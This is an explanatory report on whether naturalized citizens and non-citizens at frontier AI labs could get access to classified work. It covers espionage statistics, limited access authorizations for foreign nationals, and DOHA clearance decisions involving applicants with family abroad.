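Herbig's study comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Defense Department founded after John Walker's spy ring in the Navy came to light in 1985. PERSEREC used open sources to collect cases of Americans who committed or attempted espionage and related crimes between 1947 and 2015, including a few who died, defected or received immunity before a conviction. The study leaves out non-citizens, even those who worked with the Americans it includes. For example, it omits Yu Xin Kang, a non-citizen who carried material to Beijing for a spy ring, but includes the ring's American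 members.

| When they began spying | Americans in the study | Citizens by birth | Naturalized citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 53 | 15 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 62 | 12 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 44 | 23 |
| **Total** | **209** | **159** | **50** |

Naturalized citizens made up about a quarter of the spies overall and a third of the most recent group. In that group, 17 of the 23 naturalized spies acted at least partly from divided loyalties, compared with 13 of the 44 who were born American.

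An earlier edition of the study attracted attention in 2008 because it found that divided loyalty had become the leading motive for spying since 1990. In comments carried by History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation*, Joel Brenner, a senior counterintelligence official, compared the problem to the Revolution, when many colonists were loyal to the British king. But Herbig warned that the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to establish a trend. In her 2017 update, money was again the most common motive and divided loyalty came second.

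The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favors immigration, used much broader criteria. Its study *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh 2021) counted 1,485 people identified as spies on American soil from 1990 to 2019, including people awaiting trial, fugitives and thieves of trade secrets as well as people with convictions. Of these, 890 (59.9 percent) were foreign-born, 583 (39.3 percent) were native-born and 12 were of unknown origin.

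More than half of the 1,485 people had broken the Arms Export Control Act. Many of these were not spies in the ordinary sense, including 281 who had supplied people in Mexico, probably drug cartels and other criminals. Excluding the arms cases leaves 670 people, of whom 374 (55.8 percent) were foreign-born and 296 (44.2 percent) native-born.

Nowrasteh also estimated the yearly chance that a person would become an identified spy. Excluding arms cases, it was about 1 in 5.3 million for the foreign-born and 1 in 25.8 million for the native-born, a ratio of almost five to one. For people born in China, it was about 1 in 614,000. But his foreign-born population includes arriving visitors as well as residents, so the foreign-born figures are not the odds for a researcher who lives and works in the United States.

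Birthplace is also the wrong variable for testing a citizenship rule. Mozaffar Khazaee, who tried to send Iran documents about American fighter jet engines, counts as foreign-born in Nowrasteh's data, but he was a US citizen, so the clearance rule would not have excluded him. Of the 276 people who spied for China, 65 were native-born Americans, few of them of Chinese descent. Chinese Americans born in the United States were about 0.9 percent of all native-born spies, slightly below their share of the native-born population.

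Both studies include only people whom the authorities identified, so they may miss skilled spies. The government may also overlook spies from friendly countries while it searches hard for Chinese ones, and Nowrasteh notes that political pressure to find spies can produce weak cases. The foreign-born share may therefore partly reflect where investigators looked, though nobody knows how much.

### What a share of spies cannot show

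Naturalized citizens were 34 percent of recent American spies, but that figure alone doesn't show that they are more likely to spy than other clearance holders. That depends on their share of the people who had clearances, which no public source gives. If they held 34 percent of clearances, they spied at the same rate as everyone else, and a smaller share would mean they spied at a higher rate.

The example below uses the 67 people in Herbig's latest group, 23 naturalized and 44 born American. It assumes a constant cleared population of three million, roughly the number in 1992 according to a congressional finding in the U.S. Code. It also treats all 67 as having clearances, although 29 did not. Eleven of those 29, the largest group, passed unclassified information, and only four relied on an accomplice with classified access.

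| Assumed naturalized share of cleared people | Spies per 100,000 naturalized citizens | Spies per 100,000 citizens by birth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.3 | 1.5 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 7.7 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 34% | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

The rates cover the whole period from 1990 to 2015. In the second row, for example, naturalized citizens are 10 percent of three million people, or 300,000, and they included 23 spies, or 7.7 per 100,000. The other 2.7 million people included 44 spies, or 1.6 per 100,000. A different total than three million would change both rates but not the ratio between them.

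The 34 percent figure could therefore mean that naturalized citizens were ten times as likely to spy as other cleared people, or half as likely. The upper rows are more plausible because naturalized citizens are only about 7 percent of today's population. If they held 7 percent of clearances, they would have been about seven times as likely to spy. But even in the top row, more than 99.9 percent of the naturalized citizens with clearances were never identified as spies.

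The same rate cannot be calculated for non-citizens, because they hold no clearances and PERSEREC leaves them out of its count of spies. A low number of non-citizens caught betraying secrets while holding clearances would reflect only the rule that keeps them from getting clearances.

If the government cleared 50,000 permanent residents and they spied at the rate of citizens by birth in the table's top row, about one would be identified as a spy over 26 years. At the naturalized rate in the same row, about eight would be. The true number could fall outside that range, because permanent residents differ from both groups and the result would depend on how strictly adjudicators selected them. Nowrasteh's data include non-citizens but combine them with naturalized citizens, and most of them never went through anything like a clearance investigation.

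## Limited access authorizations for non-citizens

A limited access authorization (LAA) is the exception that lets a non-citizen see some classified information, up to the Secret level. A British specialist on a military contract can get one, but a Chinese citizen with the same skills has almost no chance. No lab could rely on LAAs for hundreds of researchers.

### The exception in the 1995 order

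The limited access authorization (LAA) comes from section 2.6 of Executive Order 12968, the same order that contains the citizenship rule. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Access to Classified Information* (1995), says an agency may give a non-citizen limited access if the agency has "compelling reasons" connected with its mission and the person has special expertise. The access must be for a specific program, project, contract, license, certificate or grant.

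The order also bars the person from seeing information at a higher level than the US government has found releasable to his or her current country of citizenship. It requires that the agency be able to investigate the last ten years of the person's life.

The ceiling depends on citizenship, not birthplace. A researcher born in Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen comes under Canada's ceiling, since she is no longer a Chinese citizen.

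The order gives no reason for the ceiling, but it helps limit the damage if someone goes home and tells his own government everything. A British employee who did so would reveal only the kind of information the US was willing to share with the UK, though the ceiling would offer less protection if Russia recruited him.

Section 2.6 also allows an agency head, or the official who runs the agency's personnel security program, to waive its conditions "to further substantial national security interests". In principle, a waiver could cover a Chinese citizen. There is no public record of how often agencies have used this power.

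The rules were once looser. *Keeping the Nation's Secrets*, the 1985 report of a commission on Defense Department security, describes a policy under which permanent residents could hold Secret clearances if the department needed their special expertise and could investigate their previous ten years. Other foreign nationals who worked for the department could get only an LAA.

The commission knew of "relatively few cases" in which the department's policies on immigrants and foreign nationals had let hostile agents in. It still thought the policies added to the risk, and that the department could tighten them without losing the people it needed. It recommended restricting permanent residents to LAAs as well. They could see only information releasable to their country of citizenship, and investigators would ordinarily have to be able to check ten years of their history. The 1995 order included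 both conditions.

### Information that an LAA cannot cover

Section 117.10(k) of the contractors' manual sets the rule for companies, and its wording is stricter than the order's. The non-citizen must have "unique or unusual skills or expertise" that a specific government contract urgently needs, and there must be no cleared or clearable US citizen readily available. The word "clearable" means that a lab cannot justify a request just by showing that none of its American specialists has a clearance yet. A senior official at the contracting agency must also approve the request.

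The eCFR text then lists the information that LAA holders cannot access. The right-hand column gives examples of AI work that each restriction would affect.

| Closed to LAA holders | AI work affected |
|---|---|
| Top Secret information | Support for models on the most highly classified networks |
| Restricted Data, and Formerly Restricted Data (mainly about the military use of nuclear weapons) | Tests of whether a model reveals nuclear weapon designs |
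| Communications security information | Classified work on codes and encryption |
| Intelligence information | Models for intelligence analysts |
| Information that the US government has not found releasable to the person's country, or has barred from foreign disclosure | Varies by program and citizenship |
| Information from other governments | Programs that use allied data |
| NATO information | NATO contracts |

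The last two rows have exceptions. DCSA allows access to another government's information if that government consents in writing. Citizens of NATO countries can see NATO information for a specific NATO contract if their own government certifies their clearance.

Limited access authorizations mostly cover Secret and Confidential military information. A non-citizen with one might therefore help run a model on a Secret network, but could not work on the nuclear testing or cryptography that officials worry about most.

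### How a company applies

DCSA processes applications for contractors' employees, and the company has to complete these steps in order:

1. It obtains a written decision from a government disclosure official, or an export license from the State Department.
2. It completes DD Form 3134 and has the program executive officer, or an equivalent official responsible for the contract, endorse it.
3. It sends DCSA the form, proof of the person's foreign citizenship, the disclosure decision or license, and a foreign clearance certificate if there is one.
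4. It submits an approved technology control plan (TCP), its written rules for who can reach controlled technology. DCSA needs the plan before it can grant the LAA.
5. Once DCSA approves the application, the company's security officer starts the SF-86 questionnaire and requests a Tier 5 investigation.

A limited access authorization (LAA) never goes above Secret, but it requires a Tier 5 investigation, the same one used for Top Secret clearances. A citizen goes through a lighter investigation for the same Secret access. If the non-citizen has lived abroad in the past ten years, DCSA may also require separate forms for those countries.

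The Department of Defense's two-page form, *Limited Access Authorization for Aliens and Foreign Nationals* (2021), asks for the applicant's unusual skills, the contract number, the city where the classified material is located and the compelling reason for not employing a US citizen. The company must also explain how it will control access to secure areas and annually reassess the person's trustworthiness.

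A checklist used by Defense Department inspectors, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Foreign National System Access* (2025), requires the person to have passed the investigation within the previous five years. If investigators cannot cover the whole period, a polygraph examination must resolve the remaining questions. If political, medical or geographical obstacles prevent the polygraph, a senior Pentagon intelligence and security official must personally approve the LAA.

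The checklist also requires that the information be releasable to the person's "country or countries" of citizenship. A researcher with British and Iranian citizenship would therefore need a favorable decision for Iran as well as Britain.

Nobody can start early, because temporary eligibility is only for citizens.

LAA holders work under close supervision. The June 2026 edition of the checklist on STIG Viewer (2026) requires a cleared US citizen to keep continuous control of the classified material, and bars LAA holders from uncontrolled access to vaults and secure rooms. Their computer accounts may give them access only to the information that the authorization specifies. DCSA also prohibits companies from posting foreign nationals abroad on programs that involve classified access, even those who intend to become US citizens.

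The account restriction could complicate AI work. A model on a Secret network may draw on documents from many offices, so an engineer who reads its logs to diagnose a fault could come across an intelligence report or an ally's data. DCSA treats any access outside the LAA's scope as a compromise, meaning an unauthorized disclosure of classified information, even if the document is only Secret.

DCSA cancels the access when the program or project ends, so the lab needs a new authorization if it wants the same person on its next classified contract. The five-year limit in the checklist suggests that the lab could reuse a recent investigation, but it would still need a disclosure decision and a new explanation of why no US citizen can do the job.

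### How officials decide what is releasable

The process for deciding what is releasable was designed for sharing secrets with governments, and the LAA applies its decisions to individual employees. The Department of Defense directive *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992), which the 2025 checklist still cites, allows sharing only when there is a "clearly defined benefit to the United States".

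The directive divides classified military information into eight categories. One covers equipment already in production or service, and another covers applied research and development. Officials can approve a release only up to the level that the National Disclosure Policy sets for that category and country. Approval to work on a system in service therefore does not guarantee approval to work on its experimental successor.

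A lab can't look up these limits because the Department of Defense gives the policy only to disclosure officials who need it. Exceptions require the Secretary of Defense, the Deputy Secretary or an interagency committee. The department's *DoDD 5230.20* (2005) rules out exceptions for individual postings of liaison officers, exchange personnel and others whom foreign governments assign to the department. LAA holders do not represent a foreign government, but their ceiling comes from the same disclosure policy.

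### Three researchers with the same skills

Suppose a lab has a contract to run a model on a Secret network to plan supply convoys. The model's routes sometimes include roads and bridges that don't exist. Three of the lab's researchers specialize in this kind of failure. One is a citizen of the United Kingdom, one of India and one of China. All three came to the United States six years ago and are on temporary visas. The contract does not involve any of the closed categories of information.

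For all three, the lab must convince the contracting agency that their expertise is unusual and urgently needed, and that no American who could get a clearance is readily available. If a naturalized colleague could do the job, none of them should get an LAA. The rest of the example assumes the agency accepts the lab's case.

The British researcher has a good chance at the next step. The United States shares much military information with Britain, so a disclosure official may well find the convoy data releasable. The lab then needs the program executive's endorsement and an approved TCP. Investigators must cover his six years in America and the four before that in Britain, where they can expect officials to cooperate. If he passes, he can work on this contract until it ends.

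The outcome for the Indian researcher is harder to predict. India and the United States signed an agreement to protect shared military information in January 2002. Rediff (2021) reports that it covered India's defense ministry and state-owned defense companies, but not private industry. The two governments signed an Industrial Security Annex in December 2019 and later planned a working group to put it into effect, according to Janes' *India, US to form industrial working group*.

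These agreements show that the United States is willing to share some classified information with India. But they cover how to protect that information and do not make any particular file releasable. A disclosure official could approve all of the convoy data for India, approve part of it, or refuse, and the lab could not reliably predict the decision. If the official approves, the Indian researcher faces the same remaining steps as her British colleague, and investigators would also have her four years in India to check.

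The Chinese researcher would almost certainly be refused access at the disclosure decision. The State Department's arms export rules, as FindLaw reproduces them, put China under a "policy of denial" along with countries such as Iran and North Korea, so the lab can't expect a license. Otherwise, an official would have to find that American military secrets can be released to China. The quality of her work and the strength of her ties to the United States do not affect either decision.

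| Step | British citizen | Indian citizen | Chinese citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual skill, no clearable American available | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Disclosure decision or export license | Likely | Uncertain | Stops here |
| DD Form 3134 and endorsement | Needed | Needed if approved | Not reached |
| Technology control plan | Needed | Needed if approved | Not reached |
| Ten-year investigation | Four years in Britain to check | Four years in India to check | Not reached |
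| Possible result | Secret access for one contract | Access up to the level releasable to India | None |

A green card would not help the Chinese researcher here. It would remove the need for an export license, but she would still be a Chinese citizen, and under the manual she could not see information that cannot be released to China. She would need an exception from the agency head.

The ceiling therefore excludes many of the people a lab would most want an exception for. In the hypothetical lab, only the 100 non-citizens from allied countries clearly start in a favorable position. The 160 from China have almost no chance of an LAA, and the 80 from India, who typically wait longest for green cards, cannot count on one.

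### How many LAAs exist and how long they take

There are no public figures for how many LAAs the government grants each year, how many are in force or how long an application takes. The Defense Department could probably produce them, since DD Form 3134 lists tracking and statistical analysis among the uses of the information it collects.

Data on ordinary clearances are also poor. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that more than 60 percent of the clearance data it reviewed, which included how long cases take, were unreliable. An official average for Tier 5 investigations might therefore be a weak guide to how long an LAA takes, and it would leave out the earlier steps of the application.

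The order of the steps suggests that the process is slow. DCSA approves the application before the security officer starts the questionnaire, so the investigation adds to the time already spent on the disclosure decision and the rest of the application. If, hypothetically, the disclosure decision took three months, the rest of the application one month and the investigation eight, the researcher would wait a year. On a two-year contract that began when the lab applied, she would have access for only half the time.

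### Whether LAAs could serve a whole lab

Limited access authorizations suit a lab that needs a few foreign specialists on one releasable program. They would work badly for hundreds of people, even if officials processed every application quickly.

The skills test becomes harder to meet as a lab requests more LAAs. A lab can plausibly say that one British researcher understands a failure that nobody else can fix. If it requests LAAs for 200 people in similar jobs, officials will reasonably doubt that all 200 have rare skills, especially when the lab employs hundreds of US citizens. Each application also needs its own endorsement and a plan for yearly reassessment, and the lab must have enough cleared citizens to supervise everyone who receives access.

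DCSA's capacity is another constraint. The agency oversees contractors on an estimated 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts, according to GAO. In 2026, GAO found that DCSA was developing a replacement computer system without continuously consulting the officials who would use it. GAO did not examine LAAs, but with these duties DCSA may struggle to handle a sudden increase in unusual cases.

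Limited access authorizations would be least useful if the government classified frontier AI development itself. If it classified the work as Top Secret, none of the hypothetical lab's 400 non-citizens could apply for one. Even at the Secret level, all 400 would have to stop work while they applied, and British or Canadian researchers would need disclosure decisions before they could return.

### The debate over widening access

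A president could widen the LAA by amending section 2.6, and agency heads could make more use of their existing power to grant exceptions. A modest change would let an LAA cover a series of related contracts instead of one. This would save allied researchers from repeated applications but would not help Chinese citizens. A larger change would replace the releasability ceiling with an individual assessment, perhaps only for permanent residents. In the hypothetical lab, this change could open the process to up to 200 people, 80 of them Chinese.

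Supporters of a wider LAA can point to the government's goals. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, calls for making the most advanced AI models available to national security staff "without delay". It directs agencies to form security partnerships with AI companies, which may include help vetting their personnel, and to start building a reserve of AI experts from outside government. These goals would be easier to meet if agencies could use more of the labs' staff. However, the public text does not mention access for non-citizens. A classified annex was due within 90 days.

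Just Security doesn't discuss LAAs, but it makes a related argument that decisions about unclassified AI work should depend on a person's contacts and conduct. It cites a State Department rule under which nationality alone does not block certain transfers of military technology. The rule allows companies to screen employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties. Officials could apply the same test to LAA applicants, alongside the Tier 5 investigation that LAAs already require.

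Before 1985, the Defense Department cleared permanent residents to the Secret level, and the commission knew of few resulting penetrations. This gives the argument only weak support, because the report does not give the number of permanent residents who held clearances.

The main objection is that individual vetting may not be good enough to replace the ceiling. At present, an LAA holder who tells his own government what he knows can reveal only information at a level the United States would have considered sharing with it. Without the ceiling, a mistake about one Chinese researcher could give the Chinese government information it was never meant to have. Investigators would also have little evidence about applicants who had recently lived in China.

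Some members of Congress doubt that vetting works even for research at the Energy Department's national laboratories, a sign of strong political resistance to wider access. In a letter reported by The Washington Times (2026), senators argued that screening Chinese scientists could overwhelm counterintelligence staff and would fail to identify the scientists' links to the Communist Party, which has 98 million members. They also warned that Beijing could compel scientists with no government ties to hand over what they had learned.

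Congress has also moved toward exclusion by nationality. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that the final defense bill for 2025 contained a provision to keep citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of the non-public areas of nuclear weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos from April 15, 2025. A president who widened the LAA for Chinese citizens would move in the opposite direction. Even Just Security, which opposes a general ban on foreign staff, accepts that labs may have to keep Chinese nationals away from tests designed to draw out weapons information.

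Widening LAA eligibility would be safest for permanent residents who have spent the last ten years in the United States, because investigators could check most of their adult lives. But many of them can already apply for citizenship or soon will, and citizenship would make them eligible for the full range of clearances. A wider LAA would do more for researchers who have lived in the country as long but are still on temporary visas, including many Indians waiting for green cards, and a rule limited to permanent residents would exclude them.

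## Investigating applicants who have lived or have family abroad

The government can refuse a clearance to a naturalized citizen because of close family abroad. In July 2026, an administrative judge denied one to a China-born engineer who had come to the United States 20 years earlier and had been a citizen for four (Harvey 2026, *ISCR Case No. 25-01093*). The judge ruled against him because his parents still lived in China and he was in touch with them every week. The judge did not question his loyalty, and his employer counted him among its best staff.

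The judge works for the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), which decides disputed clearances for contractors' employees. DOHA's published decisions, which omit the applicants' names, are the best public evidence of how the government treats foreign ties.

### What applicants must disclose

Suppose a frontier lab sponsors a researcher for a Top Secret clearance. She was born in Chengdu, where her parents still live, came to the United States for a doctorate in 2013 and became a citizen in 2025. She first fills out Standard Form 86, the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2016). The table lists the parts most relevant to life abroad.

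| Subject | What she must list | How far back |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Other citizenships and foreign passports | Ever |
| Residence | Every address | 10 years |
| Relatives | Parents, siblings, children, in-laws and others, with their citizenship | No limit |
| Foreign contacts | Non-citizens with whom she or her spouse has a close or continuing relationship | 7 years |
| Foreign property and finances | Bank accounts, investments and real estate abroad | Ever |
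| Foreign travel | Private trips, and work trips that were not official US business | 7 years |

In 2026 the residence question covers only her American addresses. She must still list her parents and a Chinese bank account that she closed as a student, however long ago she left China. A guide from DCSA (2021) stresses that the question about foreign finances has no seven-year limit, and that applicants must list even day trips to Canada or Mexico.

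The form names 16 types of relative. The trade blog post *‘Bound by Affection, Influence, or Obligation’* points out that grandparents, aunts, uncles and cousins are not among them. An applicant's grandmother in Chengdu therefore belongs under foreign contacts if the two are close. That section covers anyone to whom the applicant or her spouse is "bound by affection, influence, common interests, and/or obligation", as quoted in ClearanceJobs' *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed* (2019). A co-author in Beijing she messages every month would probably count, but someone she met once at a conference probably would not. A planned successor to the form would shorten the period for foreign contacts to five years.

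An applicant who is unsure whether to list a foreign contact should list the contact. Deliberately leaving out a relevant fact is a separate ground for denial, while listing too much carries no similar penalty.

### Records and references in other countries

Outside the United States, investigators depend on American staff at embassies and military bases and on what the host government permits. That may work well in Britain or Canada. For China, Russia or Iran, they have to rely mostly on evidence they can get elsewhere, such as immigration files, passports, diplomas, accounts from former classmates who have also emigrated, and a long interview with the applicant.

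Relatives are the hardest part of an applicant's background to check. An American official who telephoned the researcher's parents in Chengdu would reveal to anyone listening in that their daughter was applying for secret work. Much of what the government knows about an applicant's family therefore comes from the applicant. The China-born engineer himself testified that his mother had worked at a hospital's front desk and his father as a clerk in a government agency. The relatives may not know about the application. An Iraqi-American living in Baghdad told the judge in Foreman (2026), *ISCR Case No. 24-02253*, that his family did not know he had applied for a job with an American contractor.

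Missing information can count against an applicant. In *ISCR Case No. 24-02469* (Borgstrom, 2025), a test engineer with family in Russia was unsure whether his extended family still had ties to the Russian military or government. The judge noted how little the engineer knew when denying him a clearance. Yet asking a Russian uncle about his military connections over a messaging app could attract the attention that the US government fears.

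A gap in foreign records does not automatically end a citizen's application. The ten-year rule for limited access authorizations applies only to non-citizens, and an agency can approve a citizen despite an incomplete investigation if it records the approval as an exception. But doubts still count against applicants, so an applicant has reason to gather her own evidence if investigators cannot verify her early career.

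### The three guidelines on foreign ties

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (SEAD 4) contains 13 guidelines. The Department of Energy, which controls access to nuclear weapons data, replaced its own older version with them. Three deal with loyalty and foreign ties, and each lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can mitigate it (reduce it enough for approval).

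| Guideline | Facts that raise a concern | Facts that can mitigate it |
|---|---|---|
| A: Allegiance | Supporting espionage, terrorism or sedition, or sympathizing with people who engage in them | The person did not know the group's unlawful aims and left on learning of them; the involvement was brief and academic; it was long ago |
| B: Foreign influence | Contact with people abroad that creates a "heightened risk" of pressure; a potential conflict between protecting secrets and helping a foreign person or country; substantial foreign property or business | A conflict is unlikely because of who the relatives are and where they live; deep and longstanding ties to the United States; casual and infrequent contact; minor financial interests |
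| C: Foreign preference | Hiding a foreign passport; entering or leaving the United States without a US passport; taking a job with a foreign government; acquiring another citizenship | The other citizenship comes from birth or parents; it does not conflict with US security interests; the person used its benefits only before becoming American |

Guideline A is about what a person has done or supported. According to the directive, there is "no positive test for allegiance", only negative signs. Neither the China-born engineer nor the test engineer faced allegations under Guideline A.

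Guideline B causes most of the difficulty in the cases described here, because an applicant can meet its conditions without doing anything wrong. A weekly call to a parent meets them if the parent lives somewhere that creates a heightened risk, meaning more than the usual risk of having family under any foreign government. Adjudicators consider whether the country spies on Americans and whether it has a problem with terrorism. They must weigh the person's whole life, including favorable facts, but a single unresolved concern can be enough for a denial.

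### Dual citizenship and foreign passports

The rules on dual citizenship used to be stricter. Under guidelines from 2005, using foreign citizenship, including keeping a valid foreign passport, could disqualify an applicant, and applicants often gave up their foreign passports to satisfy adjudicators. When SEAD 4 replaced those guidelines, the only major change was a rewritten Guideline C, according to ClearanceJobs (2017).

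Under the current text, holding a second citizenship or using the rights that come with it can disqualify an applicant only if there is an objective conflict with American interests or the applicant tried to hide it. A French-American researcher can keep her French passport if she reports it and uses her American one to enter and leave the United States.

In June 2026 a judge cleared a Spain-born engineering professor who still had his Spanish passport and had served on advisory boards for the Spanish government. The Iraqi-American applicant also won under Guideline C. The government argued that his 2023 move back to Baghdad showed a preference for Iraq, but the judge found that merely living abroad, even in a dangerous country, met none of the guideline's conditions. The applicant still lost under Guideline B because hostile armed groups could threaten his wife, children, parents and siblings.

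The China-born researcher in the example would have no dual citizenship to report, because Chinese law ended her Chinese citizenship when she became an American. This would help her very little under Guideline B if her parents still lived in Chengdu.

### The heavier burden for family in a hostile state

If a DCSA adjudicator cannot approve an application, the agency sends the applicant a statement of reasons that lists its concerns. She then has 20 days to answer and can request a hearing, as Jones explains in *DOHA Hearings*. At the hearing, the government must prove any disputed facts to a judge by "substantial evidence", a lower standard than the balance of probabilities used in most civil trials. This is usually easy in family cases because the applicant has already listed her parents on the form. The burden then shifts to her to show that a clearance would be consistent with national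 security.

DOHA's Appeal Board places a "very heavy burden" of persuasion on an applicant whose close relatives live in a hostile country. A country can count as hostile if its policies consistently threaten American security, even if it is not at war with the United States. The Board and its judges apply this standard to China and Russia. Judge Foreman also applied it to Iraq because of the militias and terrorist groups operating there, rather than because of hostility from the Iraqi government.

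Several earlier rulings make the burden harder to meet. Judges presume that people care about their parents and their spouse's parents. They also presume that contact with immediate family is not casual, and the Board has treated a call every two or three months as frequent. The Board gives little weight to evidence that the relatives are obscure and have no political role.

Reducing contact with family abroad during the investigation does not help an applicant much. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (2026), the applicant's wife had cut back contact with her parents to improve his chances of getting a clearance. The Board held that the judge should have considered how often she spoke to them before the process began.

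An applicant can still overcome the burden in principle, since close ties to people abroad do not legally disqualify an applicant by themselves. But in 2019 and 2020 the Board reversed clearances that judges had granted to people with relatives in Hong Kong and Russia, which gives judges a reason to be cautious. If 40 percent of the hypothetical lab's 200 naturalized citizens came from China, the same share as among its non-citizens, up to 80 people could face this burden, depending on how many still have close relatives there.

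### Grants and denials compared

The China-born engineer earned his doctorate at an American university in 2010. He, his wife and their three daughters were US citizens. He owned a home in the United States and no property in China, and he had never worked for the Chinese government. Colleagues from work and church vouched for him. The judge called his scientific background extraordinary, but noted that some foreign countries would be interested in such technical research.

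The government originally raised concerns about his parents and his wife's parents. By the time of the hearing, his wife's parents had green cards and lived with her in the United States. They were still Chinese citizens, but the judge resolved the concern about them in the applicant's favor. The deciding factor was that his own parents still lived in China, where officials could stop a pension or other benefit to put pressure on him.

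A Russia-born engineer had a similar experience. He moved to the United States in 2016 because he disliked Russian politics, and became a citizen in 2022. His mother, siblings and parents-in-law remained in Russia. The judge accepted that the engineer's siblings and his wife's share of some Russian property were not a serious concern, but denied the clearance because of his mother, to whom he had sent about $5,000 over several years, and his wife's parents, with whom she spoke weekly. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' Appeal Board upheld the decision in *ISCR Case No. 25-00963* (2026).

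Fifteen years earlier, another Russia-born applicant with much the same family ties had succeeded (Heiny, 2011, *ISCR Case No. 10-00660*). He came to the United States for postgraduate study in 1994 and became a citizen in 2009. His parents, sister and parents-in-law were citizens and residents of Russia. The judge found that he had rebutted or mitigated the concern about foreign influence.

Dam (2006), in *ISCR Case No. 04-11577*, also granted a clearance to an applicant born in Iran, even though his wife's parents were there and he had visited four times on an Iranian passport. He had left Iran in 1975, and his mother, sisters and children all lived in the United States. He had since returned the passport to the Iranian embassy with a letter renouncing his Iranian citizenship.

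| Applicant | Years in the US at decision | Close family in country of birth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Iran, decided 2006 | 31 | Wife's parents | Granted |
| Born in Russia, decided 2011 | 17 | Parents, sister, spouse's parents | Granted |
| Born in Russia, decided 2026 | 10 | Mother, siblings, wife's parents | Denied |
| Born in China, decided 2026 | 20 | Parents | Denied |

Time in the United States does not explain these results, since the China-born engineer had lived there longer than the successful Russian. Where the applicants' closest relatives lived explains more of them, but it does not explain the 2011 grant. Relations with Russia had worsened greatly by 2026, and the Board requires judges to consider a country's current behavior. The Russia-born engineer lost partly because of the war in Ukraine and Russian espionage, neither of which he could influence.

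Ties to China can be much easier to overcome when the applicant has no close family there. In Goldstein (2011), *ISCR Case No. 08-06473*, the applicant had business contacts, an old friend and a small bank account in China. The judge granted the clearance because the applicant's relationships in the United States were longstanding and his financial interests in China were minimal.

The Spain-born professor's situation may most closely resemble that of many AI researchers. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00122* (Hale, 2026), the professor had founded two American technology companies with former doctoral students who were Chinese nationals. He had also advised two companies and two research institutes in Spain. By the time of the decision, one student had left the first company and the other had greatly reduced the professor's role in the second. The professor had resigned from the institutes' boards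 that April, shortly after his hearing. His parents lived in Spain, but the government offered no evidence that Spain posed a threat.

An applicant with a sister in Israel also received a clearance, even though she had served in Israeli military intelligence. The judge first approved him in January 2026 with too little explanation, and the Appeal Board sent the case back. In May, Cefola (2026) granted the clearance again in *ISCR Case No. 24-02063*, emphasizing that the sister, an American citizen, planned to move back to the United States and that Israel was a close American partner.

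Applicants with ties to friendly countries can still be denied a clearance. In May 2026, a judge denied one to a Taiwan-born consultant who had been an American citizen since 2017 and had kept his Taiwanese citizenship, according to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. In cases involving Taiwan, judges consider China's threat to the island and past attempts to illegally export American technology there.

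### How long disputed cases take

There appear to be no public figures on how often the government denies clearances because of foreign ties, or on how much longer applicants with such ties wait. DOHA's decisions can't be used to calculate a denial rate, because they cover only disputed applications. If DCSA approved an applicant with parents in China without a dispute, the case would not appear in them.

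Four of the decisions give the date of application. For example, the Russia-born engineer applied in May 2024 (Harvey 2026, the first decision in *ISCR Case No. 25-00963*).

| Applicant | Applied | Statement of reasons | Judge's decision | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China-born engineer | December 2024 | October 2025 | July 2026, denied | 19 months |
| Russia-born engineer | May 2024 | September 2025 | April 2026, denied | 23 months |
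| Iraqi-American in Baghdad | September 2023 | August 2025 | February 2026, denied | 30 months |
| Spain-born professor | July 2023 | July 2025 | June 2026, granted | 35 months |

In all four cases, more than half the wait came before the statement of reasons. The later stages were also slow, partly because a government shutdown put all of DOHA's judges on leave for 43 days in late 2025. Jones describes a software engineer whose case took 266 days from the statement of reasons to the denial, and adds that DOHA publishes no average.

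Four cases are too few to show that foreign ties caused the delay, and the professor had an unusually complicated set of companies and boards to explain. Still, the cases show that if a lab plans to use a newly naturalized researcher on classified work, a two-year contract could end before a judge decides whether she may join it.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Judges were still using the 2017 version of SEAD 4 in July 2026, and there is no public sign of a new clearance rule aimed at naturalized or dual citizens. However, the Trump administration has begun to act on its plans to denaturalize more people. In June 2026 it sought to revoke the citizenship of 17 people accused of immigration fraud, according to CBS News' *Trump administration launches largest-ever effort to denaturalize U.S. citizens accused of fraud* (2026).

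Anyone who lost their citizenship this way would also become ineligible for a clearance. Few researchers are likely to be affected, because each case has to go to court and the Supreme Court has forbidden denaturalization that focuses on political beliefs, as O’Herron (2025) explains in *Stripping Naturalized Americans of Citizenship Faces High Legal Hurdles*.

### Birthplace or leverage

One complaint is that this system penalizes people for where they were born. SEAD 4 prohibits discrimination by national origin, but most people grew up in the country where their parents live, so a rule against close family in China will mainly exclude people born in China. The engineer who was denied a clearance in July 2026 had done almost everything an immigrant can do to show commitment to the United States. Even if he had stopped calling his parents, he would hardly have met the burden, because the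 Board gives little credit for that.

The government responds that it assesses the leverage a foreign state could have over a person, not the person's origin or character. An applicant with an excellent record might still give up a secret to protect his mother. Under the executive order on contractors' clearances, a denial shall "in no sense be a determination as to the loyalty of the applicant".

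Cases of people who were American from birth support this answer. The test engineer with family in Russia was a dual citizen from birth, had attended high school and college in the United States, and already held a Secret clearance. His mother, a naturalized American, moved back to Russia in 2019 to care for her own parents. The judge found against him in December 2025 because of his close ties to her and other relatives there.

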